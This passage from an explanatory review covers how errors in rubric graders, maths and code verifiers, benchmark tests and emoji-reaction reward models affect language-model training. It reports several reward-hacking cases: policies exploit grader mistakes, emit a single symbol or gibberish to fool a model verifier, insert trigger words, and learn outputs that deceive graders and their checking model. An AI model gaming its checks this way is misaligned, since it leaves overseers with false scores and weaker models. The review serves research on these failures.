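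The combining rule may matter less than this suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and judgements fixed and found no consistent benefit from more elaborate weighting. But it tested rubrics for evaluating answers, and a policy trained against a rubric has far more opportunity to find the combinations that earn undeserved points.

### What grader errors do during training

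A grader's error rate can be small at the start of training and become large among the judgements that change the policy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger. A reference panel of three frontier models, none used in training, judged the same outputs.

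| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that wrongly gave credit, before training (medicine / science) | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
| Judgements that wrongly withheld credit, before training (medicine / science) | 6.8% / 4.4% | 3.2% / 2.4% |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

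"New credits" are criteria that the grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. They show what the policy has just learned to get credit for. With the cheap grader, most new credits were eventually false, even though it had wrongly credited only about a tenth of the medical criteria before training. One would expect this if the policy makes the easy real improvements first and then increasingly benefits from the grader's mistakes.

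The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which the researchers had not used for training. The medical policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving when training ended. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker grader in much the same way.

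Mahmoud and colleagues found three kinds of error among 53,447 cases where the grader wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. For example, an answer might name a drug but not its dose when the criterion required both. In 35%, the answer only implied what the criterion required. In the other 29%, the answer included something related but too vague, such as a general remark about side effects instead of a warning about liver damage. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. These errors are systematic because they depend on what the criterion requires and how the answer is phrased.

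A better grader does not help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader, but judges who saw no rubric still preferred the original model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that the judges without a rubric did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward including particular content, so the policy could score higher by adding claims, and the rubrics did not penalise false or irrelevant claims enough.

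Criteria can also fail to capture what a user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help to "improve my Spanish". A rubric based only on those words rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, regardless of what the rest of the prompt shows about the user's level. Even if the grader applies this rubric perfectly, the resulting labels can train the policy to ignore context.

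### Rewriting criteria, adding graders and auditing

Several papers propose ways to avoid vague or misguided criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* has rubric writers read several responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes roughly half of its improvement in agreement to specific criteria that do not overlap, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. It also recommends writing the rubric before the grader sees the output, because a model that writes criteria and grades at the same time tends to tailor the criteria to the output. *Checking the Checkers* reports that policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for those trained on rubrics written without one.

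Clearer wording has limits, however. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, the wording of criteria and the length of the answers together explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made graders agree more with each other but not with people. A clarification may lead graders to interpret an ambiguous criterion the same way, but differently from how people interpret it.

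Some researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks rubrics for defects and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the wording but omits a random selection of criteria at each step, so the criteria vary from step to step.

Combining several graders can cancel out their individual biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a group of three different models that reached 90% agreement with experts on questions about lung cancer care. Grader quality still matters, since 18 graders in *Checking the Checkers* ranged from 56% to 85% in balanced accuracy on difficult, disputed criteria, where guessing would score 50%. Voting also cannot correct mistakes that graders share, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong graders fail in the same ways.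 *Checking the Checkers* also describes policies trained with graders that reason before answering. The policies learned to write outputs that fooled both those graders and the stronger model meant to check them.

Human audits are slower but can catch some errors that the graders miss. They are most useful when they focus on criteria the policy has recently started to get credit for. A random sample of 200 such criteria would estimate a 39% error rate to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 65%. A check of the grader before training would miss that rise. Auditors will still disagree on many individual cases, as the HealthBench physicians did, so audits are more reliable for detecting a growing problem than for correcting individual labels.

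Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores. With the cheap grader, the likelihood levelled off or fell partway through training while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but the method takes the rubric as given, so it cannot reveal missing criteria.

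## Labels from automatic checks: maths answers and unit tests

For some tasks, a program can check the result without a labeller or a grader. A verifier for maths compares the policy's final answer with a stored reference answer, and a verifier for code runs the policy's program on a set of tests. Either way, the label is 1 for good or 0 for bad. These labels are cheap and look objective, but they depend on reference answers, comparison rules and tests that someone wrote, and mistakes in any of these cause label errors.

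### From an output to a 0 or a 1

A maths prompt usually includes an instruction for the policy to mark its final answer in a fixed way, such as by boxing it. The verifier extracts the marked answer, standardises its spacing and notation, and checks whether the result matches the reference answer. Simple verifiers compare the answers as text, while better ones first convert both into mathematical expressions. For code, the verifier normally gives a 1 only if the program passes every test.

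Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses these labels directly as rewards. With GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each problem, and answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where each r is 0 or 1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58. If the verifier wrongly rejects those two, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

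Unexpected formats are a common cause of such false negatives. For example, a rule-based verifier may miss that 0.5π radians equals 90° or that 3 hours equals 180 minutes (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*).

False positives can come from a wrong method that happens to give the right answer. Suppose the policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s. The result, 1/4, is correct, so the verifier marks the output good, although the method fails for almost every other fraction. This is not an error if the label is meant to record only whether the final answer is correct. Weak tests also cause false positives. A program that finds the largest number in a list, but uses 0 as its initial maximum, passes every test with positive numbers but returns 0 for a list of negative ones.

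### How often verifiers are wrong

Rule-based maths verifiers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o compare each with the reference answer. GPT-4o's judgements closely matched those of two human annotators (kappa 0.93). They then ran three popular verifiers on the answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the verifiers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a difficult dataset. On general science questions, they recognised less than 60%.

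A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers produces quite unreliable bad labels. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, it rejects about 11 of them and the 20 wrong ones, so more than a third of its bad labels are false. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Huang and colleagues also found that verifiers missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems that have more complicated answers.

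The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how a developer sets up the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* describes another audit, in which four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One verifier also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several verifiers before training and found that two wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected more answers than Math-Verify, the one it used. Even Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

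Some developers use a language model as the verifier because it can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. The table gives error rates that *Checking the Checkers* collected from separate studies.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on the MATH-500 benchmark | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 2.0% | 39.2% |

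The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from a different set of answers, some of them deliberately corrupted. It is still a useful exception to the review's finding that model-based verifiers tend to accept too many answers.

Unit tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. The original tests in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that a fuller set of tests rejected. When researchers inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong, so the fuller tests had wrongly rejected the others. In a separate audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written to repair weak ones were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

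### Tests that reject working code

Careful human review does not reliably prevent these errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a reported bug in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests are used to check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

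In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asked for a change to how a tool reads Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three faults.

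OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, where bad tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500 problems, and it did not audit 362 of the 500. The 59.4% is also not a flip rate, because a flawed test can still reject a solution that is wrong.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken (34.1%). One person audited the full set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, as described in *SWE-Bench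 Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

Some SWE-bench Pro tests are too weak rather than too strict. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The scores also suggest that models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, but if 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%.

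Models can pass broken tasks from memory, as well as through weak tests or lucky guesses. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 remembered a project's release notes and worked out from them that a fix might need a parameter the description did not require. A strict test may therefore reject an original solution and accept a remembered one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from project histories.

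Both audits are about evaluation, and neither measured how such tests affect a policy during training. But training tasks built from project histories are likely to have similar faults, because the original programmers wrote their tests to check one particular change.

### What random error does to the reward

If a verifier's errors are random, the earlier formula for random label error also gives a policy's average reward. Let p be the policy's true success rate, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. Correct answers contribute p(1 − b) and wrong ones (1 − p)a, so the expected reward is

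p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is 0.1 + 0.7p. A policy that solves 50% of problems earns 0.45 on average, and one that solves 80% earns 0.66. The true gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.21, but the better policy still ranks first. As before, the ranking stays correct whenever a and b add up to less than 1, because the gap is multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is then positive. At the MATH-500 error rates in the table above, a gap of 0.30 would shrink to 0.27 with the rule-based verifier and to 0.15 with the language model.

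GRPO changes the size of this effect because it works with advantages. Subtracting the group's mean removes a, which every answer's expected reward contains. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales what is left. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the average difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer:

(1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + (1 − a − b)p

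Here q is the share of answers that the verifier rewards. For a large group with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives:

| True success rate | Difference with a perfect verifier | Difference with errors | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

When only 10% of answers are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, rewards are rare and each one produces a large advantage. False positives make rewards more common, which raises their standard deviation and shrinks the advantage of a correct answer to less than 0.7 times its value with an error-free verifier. When 90% of answers are correct, false negatives have the same effect because they make failures more common.

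By the same formula, false positives do more damage when the policy is weak, and false negatives do more when it is strong. For a policy that solves 15% of problems, a false-negative rate of 70% with no false positives leaves a difference of 1.45, while a false-positive rate of 70% with no false negatives leaves only 0.69. For a policy that solves 95%, the figures are 0.66 and 2.47. This happens because a weak policy produces many wrong answers that the verifier can reward by mistake, while a strong one produces many correct answers that it can wrongly reject.

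Rad and colleagues conclude that random error affects how fast training proceeds but not where it ends, as long as a + b is below 1. If the sum equals 1, the rewards push the policy in no consistent direction, and if it exceeds 1, training makes wrong answers more common. This result assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a penalty, training settles at a balance between reward and drift, and a noisier verifier leaves the policy less accurate even after unlimited training.

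### Training with random errors

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's labels at chosen rates. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows the results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | 1 − a − b | Problems solved |
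|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, and false positives did more harm than false negatives, as the formula suggests for a policy this weak. But every run stopped after two passes, so the experiment does not show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

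Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much random error a policy can tolerate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and still raised Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the theory predicts slower learning at worst. El Mansouri and colleagues report losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise.

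The training set-up probably explains part of this disagreement. El Mansouri and colleagues used a drift penalty but left out clipping, a common limit on how far one training step can change an output's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test improved their result with noisy labels by about 6 points. The distribution of errors also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every label in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping the labels of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Concentrated errors may do less harm because they leave most groups untouched.

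Errors in automatic checks can also harm a model's performance on tasks other than the one being trained. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, without correction, noisy maths rewards cut one small Llama model's score on a school science test from 73.9 to 43.9. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose corrections that use estimates of the two error rates.

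False negatives from real verifiers can also leave a lasting gap in performance, although theory predicts that random errors would not. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a rule-based verifier, then repeated the training with a language model rechecking every answer that the rules rejected. The average score on six maths benchmarks reached 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the recheck, which added about a quarter to the training time. Training for longer did not close the gap, probably because the errors were not random. If the rules reject every form in which the policy writes the correct answer to a problem, the policy gets no reward for solving it, however long it trains.

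### Errors that the policy can find

The expected-reward formula treats a as a constant, but a policy in training can learn to write the kinds of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers and any answer containing a certain word, and only 1% of wrong answers contain that word at first, so a starts at 0.01. A policy that solves 80% of problems and never uses the word earns an average reward of 0.80. A policy that solves none but always uses the word earns 1.00, so it ranks above the better policy.

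In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was correct except for one chosen fault. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Most systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese. An OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify the text.

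Systematic false positives were more harmful, and the damage depended on the behaviour they encouraged. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic. Soon nearly every answer earned a reward, so the reward did little to improve the policy further. When the word was "python", the policy wrote Python code, which it could not run, and made up the result. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for a clean verifier.

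Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing a trigger, such as the word "python". A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared during training, before the policy could learn to exploit them.

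A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result. When a faulty verifier accepted near misses on either side of the true answer, accuracy plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed but led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors teach the policy to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

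How often a perfect verifier was needed depended on the fault. Using it on every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger.

Policies can also learn to exploit verifier errors that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it recovered rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But about 450 steps into training with this verifier, the policy's reward jumped, and GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish. This problem did not appear with a different verifier that was trained to give a verdict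 without writing out any reasoning.

Some false positives remain harmless because the policy never learns to produce more of them. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, the weak MBPP tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on other problems. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

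If the verifier labels outputs at random, with equal odds of good and bad, a and b are both 0.5, and the theory predicts no consistent improvement. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported an exception, which *Checking the Checkers* summarises. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition.

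Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they say favours outputs that the model already tends to write. For this Qwen model, those include solutions written as code, a style that helps it with maths. If they are right, random rewards teach the model nothing new but make it use this style more often.

Contamination is a rival explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards, and rewards for incorrect answers, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when the researchers showed the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the test problems before. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable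 gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the Qwen gains to memory and investigates how training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall.

How researchers measured the starting point may have exaggerated the gains further. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, sharply reduced the untrained Qwen models' scores. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be the models adapting to the format and recovering ability they already had.

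*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), as described in *Checking the Checkers*, disputes both main explanations. It calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to guide learning, and it finds gains in some models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. It also argues that its training data does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, but even if so, the model could already have seen the test problems.

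A later experiment supports the view that the starting model matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with coin-toss rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently drew out mathematical behaviour that the model already had, and some of the random updates then reinforced it.

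Training with deliberately wrong reference answers has also lowered performance. Zhu and Kang, whose work *Checking the Checkers* also covers, replaced correct references with the model's own mistakes. The average score across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all. They also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were correct, because the original answer was incomplete or the verifier had failed to recognise a match. An experimenter who overlooked this would train on cleaner labels than intended and underestimate the damage.

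The studies use different models, prompts and clipping rules, so the cause of the gains from random rewards is still unsettled. Whatever the cause, a rise in Qwen2.5-Math's score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the training labels were good. *Checking the Checkers* recommends comparing any new reward with a random one, on more than one family of models and on problems published after the models' training data was collected. Few studies have done this. Of the 46 in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the tolerance of noisy labels that many of them report may not hold for other models.

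## Labels from emoji reactions: Meta's chatbots

No verifier can check whether a reply cheered somebody up or suggested a film they will enjoy. The user is a better judge, and most chat products let users react to a reply with a thumb or an emoji. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart reactions to train Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users can add a heart by holding a finger on a reply. Each reply is labeled 1 if it has a heart and 0 otherwise.

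Users add hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers raised that share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. Each example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and the label. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, P[Love], on these examples as a classifier that predicts the probability of a heart.

### What a missing heart means

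A heart usually means that the user liked something, but a missing heart is only weak evidence that they didn't, because most satisfied users don't react. Suppose users like 40% of replies, add a heart to one in 400 of those, and never add one to a reply they dislike. Hearts would then appear on 0.1% of replies, which matches the observed rate. Users would have liked 39.9% of the replies without a heart, nearly the same share as among all replies. About 360,000 of the 900,000 zeros in the training set would therefore be false negatives.

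Such labels can still rank replies correctly if users are equally likely to react to every reply they like. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that they are not. Their example is copying. People copy a good factual answer into a document, but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The probability of a reaction is therefore a product:

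P(reaction) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

A classifier trained on reactions learns to predict the share of users who like a message multiplied by the share of those users who react to it. Suppose 80% of users like an explanation of a tax form, and one in 2,000 of those adds a heart. Half of users like a warm goodbye, and one in 200 of those adds a heart. The explanation gets hearts 0.04% of the time and the goodbye 0.25%, so the classifier, used as a reward model, will score the goodbye about six times as high.

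To correct for this, Wang and colleagues estimate both factors for every output: the probability m that the user likes it and the probability t that the user would react. If the user didn't react, the probability that they liked the output is m(1 − t)/(1 − mt). With m = 0.8 and t = 0.1, this is 0.78, so the output counts as 78% good and 22% bad in training. The method then updates both estimates and repeats the calculation.

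They tested it on three public datasets with known ratings by simulating users who react to only some of the outputs they like. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Silence treated as bad | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the corrected reward model also scored higher on a safety benchmark, at 0.93 compared with 0.84 for a policy whose reward model treated silence as bad.

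Real reactions would be a harder test. Only the product of m and t can be estimated from the data, and m = 0.1 with t = 0.8 gives the same product as the example above. Under those estimates, the same silent output would count as only 2% good. The correction is proven unbiased only when the estimated probabilities are right. The simulated users also reacted to at least 10% of the outputs they liked, far more often than Meta's users add hearts.

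### What resampling does to the predictions

Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts because a classifier that sees one heart in a thousand examples can do well by always predicting "no heart". The cost is that its predictions no longer match real frequencies. In the product, the odds of a heart are 1 to 999. In the training set they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher, and the classifier learns these inflated odds. A predicted probability q corresponds to a real probability of

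p = q / (q + 111(1 − q))

A prediction of 10% therefore means 0.1%, and a prediction of 50% means 0.9%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) notes that this kind of correction is exact only if resampling changes nothing but the class shares. Randomly discarding records from one class meets this condition, but inventing new examples does not. Another common remedy, Platt's scaling, fits a curve from the scores to observed outcomes. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) warns against using it blindly, because it may fit poorly.

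A higher q always gives a higher p in the formula, so resampling does not change which of two replies scores higher, but it can change which of two models has the higher average score. Suppose model A has a real heart rate of 0.2% on half of its prompts and zero on the rest, while model B has a rate of 0.095% on every prompt. A earns more hearts, but its average prediction is 9.1% and B's is 9.5%. Resampling also does not remove the false-negative labels.

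The lack of paired outputs seems to be a smaller problem. In a separate test, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one output from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two outputs than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But the labels were roughly balanced between good and bad and came from annotators who had compared the outputs, and the test did not include silent users.

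### Why hearts, and how well they predict

Meta AI also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. To choose between the signals, the researchers looked at how each related to whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, using a logistic regression that controlled for first-day chatbot use and other factors. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

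An 8% rise in the odds is small, taking a user from a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. The average rate of hearts is only a tenth of a percentage point, so a ten-point rise is enormous, and the result mostly distinguishes a few enthusiastic users from everyone else. Cheerful people may be more likely both to add hearts and to come back, in which case training for hearts might not improve retention. Thumbs-down had about as strong a relationship with retention as hearts did, but in the opposite direction. The researchers also preferred hearts because users tended to give them to encouraging, positive replies.

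On later conversations that were not in its training data, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart higher than one without a heart 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the reply, since a user who has just said thank you is more likely to add a heart whatever the reply says.

A comparison between models avoids this problem. The researchers scored the replies of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change it had produced in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the margin of error is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 is useful. A developer could use the score to reject a new version before release if it would probably get fewer hearts. The paper recommends doing this only alongside checks of helpfulness,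 accuracy and safety. It also warns that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict.

None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Once P[Love] becomes part of the reward, reward hacking can weaken the correlation.

### The live test

The researchers next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three used weights of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward model and 0.3 for the safety reward model, but the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the policy generated four replies, and training made the one with the highest weighted score more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

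| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
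| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

More weight on P[Love] produced more hearts, as intended. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive version. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The moderate version's increase could therefore be due to chance, but the aggressive version's almost certainly isn't.

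The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. The researchers conclude that P[Love] mainly affected the chatbot's personality.

The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages have no fixed meaning, because a reward model trained on preference pairs has no fixed zero point. The differences between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means the helpfulness model predicts that people would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline, which corresponds to about 52%.

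Han and colleagues chose hearts because hearts are linked with retention, but their reported results for this test cover only hearts, so it is unknown whether more users of the aggressive version came back.

### How "bye" spread

The increase in goodbyes shows how a systematic error in labels affects a model's behaviour. Users often add a heart when they have got what they wanted and are about to leave. The chatbot's last message tends to be a goodbye, so the goodbye gets the heart. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.

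A satisfied user's departure causes both hearts and goodbyes, but the reward model learns only that the two occur together, so it gives goodbyes high scores. When the policy generates four replies to a message and one of them ends the conversation warmly, that reply has an advantage. Training then makes such replies more common, including in conversations the user isn't leaving.

In one example, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was, in effect, that it had been nice chatting and to have a wonderful day. In another conversation, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The researchers saw this repetition only in the aggressive version, although use of "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate one.

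Both versions trained for hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. A question such as "What's on your mind?" invites the user to type an answer, and users who are typing seldom stop to add a heart. A reply that ends with a useful question is therefore usually labeled 0, even when the question improves the conversation.

Most of the gain in hearts must have come from something other than the goodbyes, probably the warmer tone. Even if every extra "bye" in the aggressive version had doubled the chance of a heart, the goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 additional hearts per 100,000 prompts. The word is easy to count, so it is a good warning sign, but banning it would not remove the preference for ending conversations.

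The researchers' main remedy was to keep the weight on P[Love] low. For future work, they suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. In a weighted sum, a cheerful but useless reply's high predicted heart score can offset its low helpfulness score, just as some rubrics let easy criteria compensate for a critical one.

### Refusals and facts

Users seldom add a heart when the chatbot declines a request, even if it was right to decline, so P[Love] gave some valid refusals low scores. The researchers tried to remove the examples responsible with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. One possible reason is that filtering does not add any refusals with hearts. If the remaining data contains hardly any, the reward model still learns to give refusals low scores.

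They decided against heavier filtering, which could have introduced its own biases, and relied on the separate safety reward to protect valid refusals. Violations on the safety test prompts still rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions trained to attract heart reactions. The increase is modest and did not grow with the weight on P[Love], so it is unclear how much of it came from the labels on refusals.

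Hearts are also poor labels for accuracy. Users added them to factual answers they believed were correct, but P[Love] was bad at distinguishing true replies from false ones. A user who asks when a museum opens, for example, usually cannot tell a correct time from an invented one when they add the heart. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

### Five signals from character chatbots

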